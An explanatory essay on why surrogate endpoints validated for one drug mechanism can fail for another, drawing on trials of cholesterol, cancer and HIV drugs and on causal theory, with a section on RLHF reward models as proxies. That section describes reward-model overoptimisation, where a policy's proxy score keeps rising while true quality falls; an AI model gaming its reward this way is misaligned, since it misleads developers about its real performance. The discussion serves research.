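# Why surrogate endpoints validated for one drug mechanism can fail for a new one, and how reward models fail in a similar way

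## What surrogate endpoints and reward models are, and how each is validated

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement used in a clinical trial in place of the outcome patients care about. For example, researchers testing a heart drug can measure cholesterol in the blood instead of counting heart attacks, and take a fall in cholesterol as a sign that heart attacks will fall too. A reward model plays a similar role in machine learning. It scores an AI system's outputs roughly as a human judge would, so developers can train the system without asking a person about every output. Before relying on either, researchers check surrogate endpoints against patient outcomes and reward models against human judgments. Some have passed these checks and failed later, when a new kind of drug or a newly trained AI system changed the measurement or score in a way the checks had not covered.

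The *Glossary* from the Biomarker Working Group of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the National Institutes of Health defines a clinical outcome as one that reflects how a person "feels, functions or survives". A trial that counts such an outcome, for instance heart attacks, has a clinical endpoint. A marker is a measurement related to a disease, such as a blood level or a scan result. LDL cholesterol, the cholesterol that low-density lipoprotein particles carry through the blood, is a marker. People can't feel their LDL level, but those with high levels have more heart attacks. A marker becomes a surrogate endpoint when a trial uses it to decide whether a drug worked.

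Surrogate endpoints make trials shorter, smaller and cheaper. Heart attacks are rare enough, even among people at risk, that a trial has to follow thousands of patients for years to distinguish a difference between two groups from chance. LDL responds within weeks. The FDA approved enlicitide, a cholesterol pill, in July 2026 on the basis of two trials, one of which enrolled 2,900 adults (NEJM Clinician). The manufacturer, Merck (2026), reported that LDL fell by 56 and 59 per cent relative to placebo in the two trials at week 24. The trial that measures cardiovascular illness and death has more than 14,500 participants and was still running when the drug was approved (HCPLive, 2026). Cancer researchers have the same problem. In one form of early breast cancer, it takes about 13 years for a fifth of patients to die but only about six for a fifth to have relapsed or died, so *Surrogacy Beyond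 Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) suggests that counting relapses as well as deaths might halve the wait for a result.

### Predicting patients and predicting trials

People with high LDL have more heart attacks. This association across individuals is enough for a doctor to identify which patients are at higher risk, but a drug developer needs to know whether a drug that lowers LDL by a certain amount will also lower the heart attack rate by a predictable amount. Answering that takes several trials, because each trial gives only one pair of numbers: the drug's effect on LDL and its effect on the heart attack rate. The relation between these two effects across trials is the trial-level association.

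Here are five invented trials of one cholesterol drug class.

| Trial | Fall in LDL compared with control (mmol/L) | Heart attacks per 10,000 patients a year, control | Heart attacks per 10,000 patients a year, drug | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 200 | 172 | 0.86 |
| B | 0.8 | 100 | 87 | 0.87 |
| C | 1.0 | 150 | 114 | 0.76 |
| D | 1.3 | 100 | 77 | 0.77 |
| E | 1.6 | 200 | 132 | 0.66 |

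The hazard ratio is the rate of events under treatment divided by the rate under control. In trial A that is 172 divided by 200, or 0.86, which means 14 per cent fewer heart attacks. Below 1 favours the drug. (Real trials estimate it from the timing of each event, but the reading is the same.)

We can plot the hazard ratios against the falls in LDL and draw the best straight line through the five points. R-squared is the share of the variation in hazard ratios that the line accounts for. It runs from 0, where knowing the LDL fall doesn't help predict the hazard ratio, to 1, where every trial sits exactly on the line. Here it is 0.83. For a sixth trial that lowered LDL by 1.5 mmol/L, the line predicts a hazard ratio of about 0.70. This forecast is uncertain because it rests on only five points. Even real analyses with many thousands of patients tend to have wide margins of error, because precision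 depends on the number of trials rather than the number of patients.

Analysts often want to compare trials of weak and strong drugs directly. *Cardiovascular event rate modifies response to pharmacologic LDL-C lowering in primary prevention*, a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many trials), does this by dividing the logarithm of each trial's hazard ratio by that trial's fall in LDL, then converting the result back to a hazard ratio. Trial E's hazard ratio of 0.66 becomes 0.77 per 1 mmol/L fall in LDL.

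Suppose instead that the same five hazard ratios were in a different order, 0.87, 0.76, 0.66, 0.77 and 0.86 for trials A to E. R-squared would drop to almost zero. The drug would still prevent heart attacks in every trial, and within each trial, patients with lower LDL might still have fewer of them. But the size of the LDL reduction would no longer predict the size of the benefit.

Pathological complete response in breast cancer is a real example. It means that the surgeon finds no invasive tumour left in a patient who received drugs before surgery. Buyse and colleagues discuss an earlier meta-analysis of 12 trials and 11,955 patients, in which patients with a complete response had a hazard ratio of 0.44 for relapse and other events compared with the rest. Complete response is therefore an excellent predictor of how a patient will fare. Across the trials, though, R-squared was 0.03, so a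 treatment that produced more complete responses than its rival did not reliably produce fewer relapses. Disease-free survival (the time until relapse or death) was a much better surrogate for overall survival in trials of drugs against HER2-positive breast cancer. Its R-squared was 0.85 across eight trials and 21,480 patients, after the analysts excluded one outlying trial.

A marker can predict individual patients' survival well but predict a treatment's effect on survival poorly. A patient with a less dangerous tumour tends to respond well and to live longer, whatever drug she gets, and this alone produces a strong association between response and survival across individuals. Doctors who see tumour left at surgery may also give more aggressive treatment afterwards, which can erase the difference between the two arms of the trial. Critics of the 0.03 point out that it came from only 12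 trials, which compared very different treatments and mixed several subtypes of breast cancer. These are fair reasons to doubt that the true figure is near zero, but they don't justify using the 0.44 instead, because it measures something different.

A strong trial-level association can also weaken over time. In advanced colorectal cancer, progression-free survival (the time until the tumour grows or the patient dies) had an R-squared of 0.98 with overall survival in 10 trials from a period when patients had few other drugs available after progression. In a later analysis of 22 trials, the R-squared was 0.46. Buyse and colleagues suggest that the increase in treatments available after progression may explain such declines.

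### What the regulator accepts, and for which drugs

The FDA sorts surrogates into levels by the evidence behind them. A validated surrogate can support traditional approval without a further trial to show that patients benefit. According to the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Validated Surrogate Endpoint*, validation generally requires a clear biological rationale and, in most cases, several randomised trials in which the effect on the marker predicted the effect on the clinical endpoint. LDL cholesterol is a validated surrogate for cardiovascular events, and blood pressure is one for stroke.

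A *reasonably likely* surrogate has a strong rationale but not enough trial data. It can support accelerated approval, a faster route for drugs against serious diseases, and the manufacturer has typically had to run a confirmatory trial after the drug is on sale. Complete response in breast cancer is at this level, despite its R-squared, and so is the clearing of amyloid plaques from the brain in Alzheimer's disease. The Alzheimer's drug lecanemab won accelerated approval based on plaque clearance in January 2023, and traditional approval six months later, after a trial with positive clinical results (Chen, 2026, *Surrogate endpoint in Alzheimer's disease*). *Candidate* surrogates are one level lower. Researchers are still evaluating them, and they support neither kind of approval.

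According to the FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*, the agency approved 45 per cent of new drugs between 2010 and 2012 on the basis of a surrogate endpoint.

Validation always applies to a particular context, which includes the drug's mechanism of action, the biological step through which the drug works. Drugs that share a mechanism form a drug class. Statins block an enzyme that the liver uses to make cholesterol. PCSK9 inhibitors, the class that includes enlicitide, leave the liver with more LDL receptors, which remove LDL from the blood. Both classes lower LDL, but through different causal routes (the chains of causes by which an intervention changes a marker). In its public *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*, the FDA lists mechanisms beside markers and warns that whether a surrogate is acceptable depends partly on the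 mechanism.

Suppose the five invented trials all tested statins, and a company now has a drug of a new class that lowers LDL by 1.5 mmol/L. Can the company read 0.70 off the line for its drug?

At least two explanations fit the table equally well. In one, the whole benefit comes from lowering LDL, and any drug that lowers it by the same amount should do about as much good, provided it does no separate harm. In the other, statins also protect the heart in another way, such as by calming inflammation in the artery wall, and stronger doses do this more. A drug that only lowers LDL will then fall short of 0.70. Both explanations are consistent with an R-squared of 0.83. Another 20 statin trials would estimate the line more precisely but wouldn't help anyone choose between the explanations, because the two effects would rise and fall together in every trial. And if the new drug has a harm of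 its own, such as raising blood pressure, the statin trials would not show it. Buyse and colleagues make the general point that the direct and indirect effects on survival of a drug with a novel mechanism may differ substantially from those of older drugs.

Inferring clinical benefit from a surrogate is much safer when a new drug belongs to an established class. The FDA-NIH group finds validated surrogates useful in these classes because a placebo-controlled trial that waits for heart attacks or strokes would be unethical.

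### Reward models

Developers of chatbots and other language models also have a measurement problem, because they want helpful answers but have no formula for helpfulness. They can, however, show people two answers and ask which is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model to turn these choices into a training signal. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes the reward model as a proxy objective. In a survey with the same main title, the statisticians Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) call it a "surrogate objective".

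Later work built on the method OpenAI used for InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Each ranking contains between six and 36 pairwise comparisons, depending on the number of answers. The researchers collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts.

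They then fitted a model to predict the choices. It was itself a language model, with the last layer swapped for one that puts out a single number, the score. The standard way to link scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

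If two responses have the same score, the predicted chance that people prefer either one is 50 per cent. If one response scores one point higher, the chance that people prefer it rises to 73 per cent, and at three points higher it is 95 per cent. Fitting the model means adjusting its parameters to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Only the differences between scores matter, since adding ten to every score leaves the predictions unchanged.

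To validate a reward model, researchers keep some comparisons out of the fitting and count how often the model gives the higher score to the answer people preferred. Ouyang and colleagues also split their contractors into five groups, fitting models on four and testing them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted the choices of the new contractors 69.6 per cent of the time, against 72.4 per cent for the contractors whose choices had gone into the fitting. The drop is small, so the models had learned something more general than the tastes of particular people. Neither figure should be expected to be near 100 per cent, because people disagree with each other about which answer is better.

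Newer tests are harder and use answers with a clearer right and wrong. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, most of them real user requests not used in earlier tests. For most prompts, a reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing would score 25 per cent. The best of more than 100 models averaged 84.1 per cent, but scored only 66.3 per cent on judging whether an answer obeys a precise instruction, such as avoiding a certain letter.

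After the check, developers use the reward model to score answers from an AI model called the *policy*. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. This process repeats many times. A simpler method, best-of-n sampling, draws n answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy.

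Either way, the outputs drift from those of the starting policy, and KL divergence measures how far. It is the logarithm of how many times more likely an answer is under the new policy than under the starting one, averaged over the answers the new policy gives, and it is zero if nothing has changed. If the starting policy chose between two answers evenly and the new one picks the first 90 per cent of the time, the divergence is 0.37 (in units called nats). Best-of-n sampling has a divergence of 0.64 with four answers and about 6 with a thousand. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty proportional to this divergence from the reward to keep the policy from drifting too far, and Lambert reports that most implementations still did so in 2026.

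The score that the policy trains on is the *proxy score*. To check whether the answers are really improving, researchers need a second score that they trust more, the *gold score*. Fresh human judgements could provide it, but they are expensive to collect in bulk, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on 90% of those labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised against the smaller models while tracking the large model's score. *Overoptimisation* occurs when the proxy score keeps rising after the gold score has begun to fall.

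A good result on held-out comparisons does not rule this out, because of where the comparisons come from. Most of those in InstructGPT were between answers from policies trained only to imitate human-written examples, so the 70 per cent accuracy describes how well the reward model ranks answers of that sort. Optimisation then favours whatever scores highest, including answers that hardly ever appeared in the data. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) draws the same distinction between accuracy on familiar data and a well-aligned policy, and Malik and colleagues found a version of it in practice. Scores on their benchmark closely tracked the results of best-of-n sampling, but in reinforcement learning a reward model with a high score could still produce a much worse policy if it and the policy were built from different families of language model.

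## Causal theory: when a marker's validity carries over to a new treatment

The five invented cholesterol trials could not show whether the drugs prevented heart attacks by lowering LDL or partly in some other way. Causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to their effects, help show why this matters for the next drug. In *Surrogate end points in clinical trials* (1996), Thomas Fleming and David DeMets drew one diagram in which a surrogate endpoint works and four in which it fails. In the diagram where it works, the disease harms patients only through the marker, and the treatment acts only on that path. Fleming later explained the four failures with examples in a talk printed in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011).

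### Four diagrams of failure

The marker may lie off the causal path. The disease changes the marker and separately harms the patient, so sicker patients have worse marker values, but improving the marker doesn't help them. Pregnant women with HIV who have more CD4 cells (a type of immune cell) infect their babies less often, yet Fleming said that raising the count with interleukin-2 late in pregnancy has no effect on transmission. Such a marker can still predict benefit in every trial of older drugs if those drugs all treat the disease itself, because the marker and the patient then improve together. It will wrongly predict benefit from the first drug that improves only the marker.

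In another diagram, the disease harms patients along several paths, and the treatment acts only on the one that runs through the marker. Fleming's talk gave the example of patients who carry vancomycin-resistant enterococci, a type of bacteria, in the gut and are at risk of bloodstream infections. A trial that counted those infections would need more than 1,000 patients, so researchers wanted to count instead how often an antibiotic cleared the bacteria from the gut. But the bacteria also live on the skin, and an antibiotic that clears only the gut leaves that source in place. Here too, the marker's record with older drugs can be flawless, because drugs that reduce a disease at its source weaken all of its paths at once. The marker then tracks the total benefit even though only part of that benefit runs through it.

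A treatment can also work by paths that the marker misses. Children with chronic granulomatous disease get serious infections because their immune cells kill bacteria poorly. Researchers planned to test gamma-interferon by measuring bacterial killing, partly to spare half of the children three placebo injections a week. They worried that this measure might mislead them, so they ran a 12-month trial with clinical endpoints instead. The drug reduced the clinical endpoint by 70 per cent but had no effect on bacterial killing, so researchers relying on the surrogate would have rejected an effective drug.

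In the last diagram the treatment has effects unrelated to the disease. The heart drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, and in a placebo-controlled trial they tripled the death rate. A higher dose of a familiar drug can be enough. Epogen raises the haematocrit, the share of the blood that consists of red cells, in patients with kidney failure. Within each arm of a trial that compared a high dose with the standard one, a haematocrit 10 points higher went with a 30 per cent lower risk of death. The high dose raised it by almost 10 points, so Fleming would have expected at least 25 per cent fewer deaths. There were 30 per cent more, which he put down partly to blood clots. (The 30 per cent was an association across individuals, which is weak evidence about a treatment in any case.)

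All four failures can arise with a new mechanism even if the marker has a flawless record for an old one, because none of the earlier trials tested a drug that works by the new mechanism. That record also doesn't show that the older drugs were free of these problems. Suppose a diabetes drug reduces heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by 20 per cent, exactly as its effect on blood sugar predicts. Fleming pointed out that the drug might also have a benefit and a harm, both unrelated to blood sugar, that cancel out. Trials measure only the net effect, so they would not reveal the harm, and the next drug might have it without the benefit.

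### A worked example

Suppose a disease has an upstream cause, and every older drug works by reducing it. Each unit of reduction improves the marker by 1 point and the outcome by 0.5 points. A drug that improves the marker by 4 points improves the outcome by 2, and a drug that improves the marker by 12 improves the outcome by 6. Across trials, a regression of the outcome effect on the marker effect has a slope of 0.5 and an R-squared of 1.

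A new drug improves the marker by 20 points directly, without changing the upstream cause. Based on the record, the outcome should improve by 10 points. But each point of marker improvement produced this way improves the outcome by only 0.1 points, for a gain of 2. The drug also has a side effect that worsens the outcome by 3 points, so patients end up 1 point worse off.

A single equation describes the older drugs and the new one:

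outcome gain = 0.1 × marker gain + 0.4 × upstream reduction − side effect

For an older drug, the marker gain equals the upstream reduction, so the two terms add up to 0.5 per point. For the new drug, the upstream reduction is zero. Of the 11-point gap between forecast and result, 8 points come from the paths the new drug doesn't affect (0.4 × 20) and 3 from the side effect.

| Drug | Upstream reduction | Marker gain | Predicted outcome gain | True outcome gain |
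|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak older drug | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Strong older drug | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| New drug | 0 | 20 | 10 | −1 |
| New drug without its side effect | 0 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Drug worth 5 points by a path that misses the marker | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Trials of the older drugs show only the sum of 0.1 and 0.4. Their results would be the same if the marker's own effect were the full 0.5, in which case the new drug would produce a gain of 7, or if the marker had no effect, in which case the new drug would produce a loss of 3. To tell these cases apart, someone has to change the marker without changing the upstream cause and then see what happens to patients.

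### The Prentice criterion

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a test for surrogates that is still the usual starting point. Once the marker is known, the treatment should carry no further information about the outcome. With T for the treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the outcome:

P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

In practice, researchers compare treated and untreated patients who have the same marker value. If the treated patients do better or worse, the treatment has affected them in a way that the marker doesn't reflect.

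The older drugs in the worked example pass this test. Suppose patients initially differ only in the upstream cause, so that an untreated patient with a marker of 30 has an outcome of 15. A patient whose marker an older drug has raised from 10 to 30 also has an outcome of 15, because the drug has made her like the untreated patient in every respect that affects the outcome. The new drug can also raise a patient's marker from 10 to 30, but her outcome starts at 5, gains 2 and loses 3, and ends at 4. At the same marker value, patients on the new drug therefore do 11 points worse than untreated patients, which equals the error in the forecast.

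So the criterion describes one treatment compared with one control. A marker that meets it for a statin may not meet it for a drug with another mechanism. Checking the new drug requires measuring the outcome in a trial of that drug, which is the trial the surrogate was supposed to replace.

If a treatment meets the criterion and changed the outcome, it must also have changed the marker. *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?* warns that the converse does not follow, even for that treatment. For example, if patients do best at a moderate marker value, a drug that takes them from too low to too high has a large effect on the marker but may have none on the average outcome.

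The criterion can also hold while the treatment harms many people. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) constructs an example in which the treatment worsens nobody's marker and a better marker value harms nobody. Whether or not they are treated, 50 per cent of patients with the bad marker value do well, as do 75 per cent of those with the good value, so the criterion holds exactly. Yet 23.5 per cent of patients do badly with the treatment and would have done well without it. A slightly larger group gains, so the treatment still raises the share who do well by 3 percentage points.

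### The surrogate paradox

The new drug in the worked example improved a marker that is positively related to the outcome and made the outcome worse. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named this the surrogate paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points*. Their more surprising result was that it can happen without any side effect, even if the treatment affects the outcome only through the marker. (Statisticians call a marker with this property a strong surrogate.)

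They illustrated it with invented figures for a drug against irregular heartbeats. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) reproduces these figures. In the example, there are two types of patient, and doctors can't tell them apart.

| | Vulnerable patients (30%) | Other patients (70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal rhythm without the drug | 98% | 2% |
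| Normal rhythm with the drug | 79% | 99% |
| Survival if the rhythm is abnormal | 0% | 98% |
| Survival if the rhythm is normal | 98% | 99% |

The drug raises the share of patients with a normal rhythm by 62 percentage points. Survival would be 30 points higher if every patient had a normal rhythm than if every patient had an abnormal one. Multiplying these effects gives a predicted survival gain of about 19 points, but the drug lowers survival by 5 points. Nearly all of the improvement in rhythm occurs in patients who would have survived anyway, while the drug disturbs the rhythm of some patients who need a normal rhythm to survive.

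Among the trial's patients with an abnormal rhythm, 97 per cent survive without the drug and only 10 per cent with it. This is because the drug changes which patients have an abnormal rhythm: about 1 per cent of them are vulnerable without it and 90 per cent with it. The drug does nothing further to these patients. Patient type is a confounder because it influences both the marker and the outcome, and randomising the treatment doesn't remove it because nobody randomised the marker. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) states the general rule. Even when the whole effect runs through the marker, treated and untreated patients with the same marker value have the same average outcome only if nothing confounds marker and outcome. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* traces a weakness of the Prentice criterion to the same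 source, since comparing patients who happen to share a marker value differs from holding the marker fixed by experiment.

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions that VanderWeele (2013) drew from the possible causes of a paradox. Might the treatment harm the outcome directly, bypassing the marker? Might confounding explain the association between marker and outcome? Might the treatment change the marker in different people from those whose outcome depends on it? Fleming and DeMets's diagrams cover direct harm and a marker that is off the causal path. They don't cover the third possibility, because each diagram shows a single set of arrows for everyone. Answering "probably not" to all three questions gives some confidence, but the answers are judgements about biology that have to be made again for each mechanism.

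Statisticians have also looked for conditions that rule the paradox out. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives a set of three:

1. In each arm, patients with better marker values have better outcomes.
2. The treatment shifts the whole distribution of marker values in the good direction.
3. At every marker value, treated patients do at least as well as untreated ones.

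These conditions are enough because we can get from the average outcome in the control arm to the average outcome under treatment in two steps, neither of which can lower the average. The first step replaces the control patients' marker values with the better values of the treated arm. The second replaces the control patients' outcomes at each marker value with those of treated patients. In the worked example, where the conditions do not all hold, the second step lowers the average by 11 points.

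A trial that measures only the marker can check only one condition on the list, the shift in marker values. Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025) point out in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* that confirming the conditions in an old study protects a new one only if the relation between marker and outcome stays exactly the same, which they consider unlikely.

Yin and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty. Their test uses outcomes from an earlier study of the control treatment, marker values from the new trial, and the size of the marker's causal effect on the outcome. It excludes a paradox if that effect exceeds a threshold calculated from the data. With the heart-rhythm figures, the threshold is 37 percentage points and the marker's effect is only 30, so the test correctly does not exclude a paradox. The test doesn't need outcomes from patients on the new drug, which is an advantage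 when the mechanism is new. But the basic version assumes that the drug works only through the marker, so it would have missed the side effect in the worked example, and researchers still need to know the size of the marker's causal effect.

### When the same effects add up differently

In 2002, the statisticians Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin introduced another approach, which sorts patients by the marker values they would have under treatment and under control. If the marker can only be good or bad, there are four groups: patients whose marker would be good either way, bad either way, improved by the treatment, or worsened by it. A marker is a good *principal surrogate* if the treatment has no average effect on the outcome in patients whose marker it doesn't change, and some effect in patients whose marker it does change.

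A principal surrogate verified in one trial can still mislead in the next, even though the criterion looks more robust than a correlation because it compares the same people under two treatments. Jiang, Ding and Geng (2015) show this with a small calculation in *Principal causal effect identification and surrogate endpoint evaluation by multiple trials*. In their example, treatment raises the chance of a good outcome by 40 percentage points among patients whose marker it improves and lowers it by 60 points among those whose marker it worsens.

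| | Marker improved | Marker worsened | Net effect on marker | Net effect on outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation trial | 40% of patients | 20% of patients | +20 points | 0.4 × 40 − 0.2 × 60 = +4 points |
| New trial | 40% of patients | 30% of patients | +10 points | 0.4 × 40 − 0.3 × 60 = −2 points |

Each group responds in the new trial just as it did before. The only difference is that more patients' markers get worse, which is enough to turn a benefit into a harm while the marker still improves on average. This reversal is impossible if the treatment worsens nobody's marker, or if the benefit to a patient whose marker improves is at least as large as the harm to one whose marker worsens. The first condition is a strong assumption for a real drug. Jiang and colleagues found it untenable when they analysed colon cancer trials, although relapse within three years did qualify as a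 valid surrogate for death within five.

Jiang and colleagues also consider using estimates from drug A to interpret marker results for a new drug B. Suppose drug A improved the outcome by 50 points in patients whose marker it improved and worsened it by 40 in those whose marker it worsened, and drug B improves the marker by 20 points overall. Drug B should then improve the outcome by between 10 and 14 points. The calculation assumes that a patient whose marker improves on drug B benefits as much as one whose marker improves on drug A. They leave experts in the disease to judge whether this is plausible. For a drug with a new mechanism, this assumption is exactly what is in dispute, and the new drug in the worked example violates it.

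### Transportability

Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, computer scientists who work on causal inference, developed a general theory of when a causal finding carries over to a new setting. A finding is *transportable* if an analyst can calculate it for the new setting from experiments in the old one and observations in the new one. The analyst draws a causal diagram, marks each variable whose causes may work differently in the new setting, and uses the diagram to determine whether the calculation is possible.

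In the causal diagram for the worked example, the older drugs have one arrow, into the upstream cause. The new drug has one arrow into the marker and another directly into the outcome. Predicting its effect requires knowing how much a one-point improvement in the marker improves the outcome by itself (0.1) and how much harm the side effect does (3). The old trials provide only the 0.5, and marker readings from the new trial provide neither number, so the prediction is not transportable. It would be transportable if other evidence established the marker's own effect on the outcome and showed that the drug affects the outcome only through the marker.

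Most statistical methods use no diagram and instead assume that the *conditional mean* stays the same, meaning that among patients in a given arm with a given marker value, the average outcome is the same in the new study as in the old one. The analyst can then draw a curve of average outcome against marker value for each arm of the old study, read off a predicted outcome for every patient in the new study, and subtract the control average from the treated average. For the new drug in the worked example, this gives the forecast of 10.

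The assumption can fail even when the Prentice criterion holds. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* includes a simulated case in which treated and untreated patients with the same marker value do equally well in the new experiment, but the curve fitted to historical data no longer applies. For example, better background care might halve the benefit of each point of marker improvement, from 0.5 to 0.25. A drug that improves the marker by 20 points would then provide a benefit of 5 in the new population instead of 10. Comparing the two arms at the same marker value would not reveal this problem.

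Some newer methods allow populations to differ but keep the treatment fixed. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose one in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*. No trial observes the same patient both with and without treatment, so the data are compatible with many accounts of who benefits. Their method rescales the marker to predict individual benefit as well as possible under the least favourable of those accounts. If the data are compatible with marker and outcome moving in opposite directions, the rescaled marker shrinks towards zero, which in effect means ignoring it. To apply the result elsewhere, they adjust for differences in patients' characteristics, such as age, and assume that patients with the same characteristics would respond to the treatment in the same way in both places. That assumption is reasonable for one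 drug in two countries, but it doesn't cover two drugs with different mechanisms.

### Estimating the risk of a paradox

The resilience measures of Hsiao and colleagues quantify how far the curves would have to move before an apparent benefit became a harm, rather than assuming that the curves stay the same. Calculating them requires one old study with data on both the marker and the outcome, and a new study with data on the marker only.

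1. Estimate the curve of average outcome against marker value in each arm of the old study.
2. Generate a random pair of new curves, one for each arm, that stray from the old ones by a controlled amount. In the main version one setting fixes how far they stray and another how smoothly.
3. Read off an outcome for every patient in the new study from these curves, and subtract the control average from the treated average. This gives one possible treatment effect.
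4. Repeat, for example 500 times.

The share of negative effects is the *resilience probability*. Despite the name, a high value means a high risk of a paradox. The *resilience bound* is a low percentile of the effects, such as the 10th, and a bound above zero is reassuring. The *resilience set* contains all the settings for which the bound is zero or higher.

Hsiao and colleagues tried this on two HIV trials, each comparing a three-drug treatment with a two-drug one. The marker was the change in CD4 count, and the outcome was the change in the amount of virus in the blood, also a laboratory measurement. The resilience probability was 1.4 per cent and the bound was above zero. The bound would have been negative if the analysts had allowed the curves to deviate further. They had to choose how much deviation to allow, because a single old study does not show how much such curves vary between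 studies.

The worked example shows how much this choice matters. In the main version, the possible effects follow a bell curve centred on the effect that the old curves predict, here a gain of 10. If the analyst's settings give the curve a standard deviation of 2, the estimated chance of a loss is about 3 in 10 million. With a standard deviation of 6 it is 5 per cent, and with 20 it is 31 per cent. It can never reach 50 per cent, however wide the curve, because the centre stays at a gain. The true result is a loss of 1. With wide settings such a result is at least plausible, but nothing in the old study indicates that the analyst should choose them.

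Having several old studies helps with this. Earlier methods that use several studies, including the one in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, assume that effects vary between trials according to a normal distribution. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (Hsiao and Parast, 2026) uses more flexible curves. It treats the curves in each study as random draws from a common family, estimates the family's average curve and spread from the old studies, and treats the new study as one more draw. As before, the method then generates many possible outcomes for the new patients and counts how often the treatment does harm.

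In simulations this worked well when the curves were flexible enough. With straight lines instead, the estimates could be badly wrong. In one setting the estimated risk was 84 per cent when the true risk was 8 per cent.

The real example came from schizophrenia trials that compared risperidone with haloperidol. Hsiao and Parast treated the patients of each of 28 psychiatrists as a separate study, with at least six patients per arm. They used a short symptom questionnaire as the marker and a longer one as the outcome. They then set aside one psychiatrist whose patients showed a paradox and one whose patients did not, and estimated the risk of a paradox for each from the other 26. The estimates were 15 per cent and 2 per cent respectively, and they concluded that the method can tell such cases apart. The standard errors were 34.5 and 30.8 percentage points, so the difference could easily be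 chance.

All 28 psychiatrists also prescribed the same two drugs. The spread between their curves reflects differences in patients and practice, plus noise from small groups, and contains no information about what a third drug would do. The same is true of the HIV example, where both trials added a third drug to a two-drug treatment. Both methods can describe a drift away from an old relation. They can describe a new mechanism only if the spread they allow is wide enough to include it. The old studies can justify a spread that wide only if they cover many mechanisms and the new mechanism differs from those no more than they differ from one another.

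After Fleming's talk, a participant asked whether researchers could reduce the problem by deliberately studying different kinds of treatment. Fleming replied that finding the same result across many treatment classes with different mechanisms would support a marker. But he said the evidence on blood lipids and heart disease had seemed to show such consistency until the outcome trial of torcetrapib, a CETP inhibitor.

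## Randomised trials in which a new kind of drug moved the marker but patients did not benefit

Torcetrapib improved two cholesterol markers but increased deaths. It also raised blood pressure, so researchers still argue about whether the markers failed or the drug was toxic. The same dispute arises over most drugs that improve a marker without helping patients. An HIV treatment is an easier case to start with because its investigators calculated how much benefit the marker predicted and compared that with patients' actual outcomes.

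### CD4 count and interleukin-2

HIV infects and kills CD4 cells. As the CD4 count falls, patients become vulnerable to opportunistic diseases, which a healthy immune system usually prevents. Antiretroviral drugs stop the virus from multiplying. The CD4 count then recovers, and patients live longer. Doctors therefore came to see a rising count as a sign that treatment was working, although the rise explains only part of the drugs' benefit.

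Injections of interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use as a signal, raise the CD4 count by a different route, without suppressing the virus. *Incomplete Immune Recovery in HIV Infection* attributes the increase mainly to existing cells multiplying, while the large trials' investigators emphasised that the cells live longer.

*IL-2 in HIV* (Levin, 2009) reproduces the investigators' paper on two of these trials, SILCAAT and ESPRIT. Patients received antiretroviral drugs alone or with five-day courses of interleukin-2, eight weeks apart. The clinical endpoint was an opportunistic disease or death from any cause.

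| | SILCAAT | ESPRIT |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,695 | 4,111 |
| CD4 count at entry (cells per mm³) | 50 to 299 | 300 or more |
| Median follow-up | 7.6 years | 7.0 years |
| Average CD4 gain over antiretroviral drugs alone | 53 | 159 |
| Hazard ratio predicted from the CD4 gain | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Hazard ratio observed (95% confidence interval) | 0.91 (0.70 to 1.18) | 0.94 (0.75 to 1.16) |

(The confidence interval is the range of hazard ratios reasonably compatible with the data.)

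To make the predictions, the investigators estimated how the risk of disease or death changed with the latest CD4 count in patients on antiretroviral drugs alone. In ESPRIT, the natural logarithm of the risk fell by 3.049 for each tenfold increase in the count. Interleukin-2 raised the count by about a quarter, or 0.099 on a scale where a tenfold increase is 1. Multiplying the two gives a fall of 0.302 in the logarithm of the risk, or a predicted hazard ratio of 0.74.

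The investigators thought it unlikely that they had missed benefits as large as those predicted, but the data support this only narrowly. The predicted hazard ratio for SILCAAT, 0.80, lies inside that trial's interval, and the ESPRIT prediction lies just outside its own. Pooling the two trials gives a hazard ratio of about 0.93, with an interval from 0.78 to 1.10, against a pooled prediction of 0.77. The full benefit is unlikely, but a benefit half as large would fit the data. The predictions were also weak, because they came from an association across individuals.

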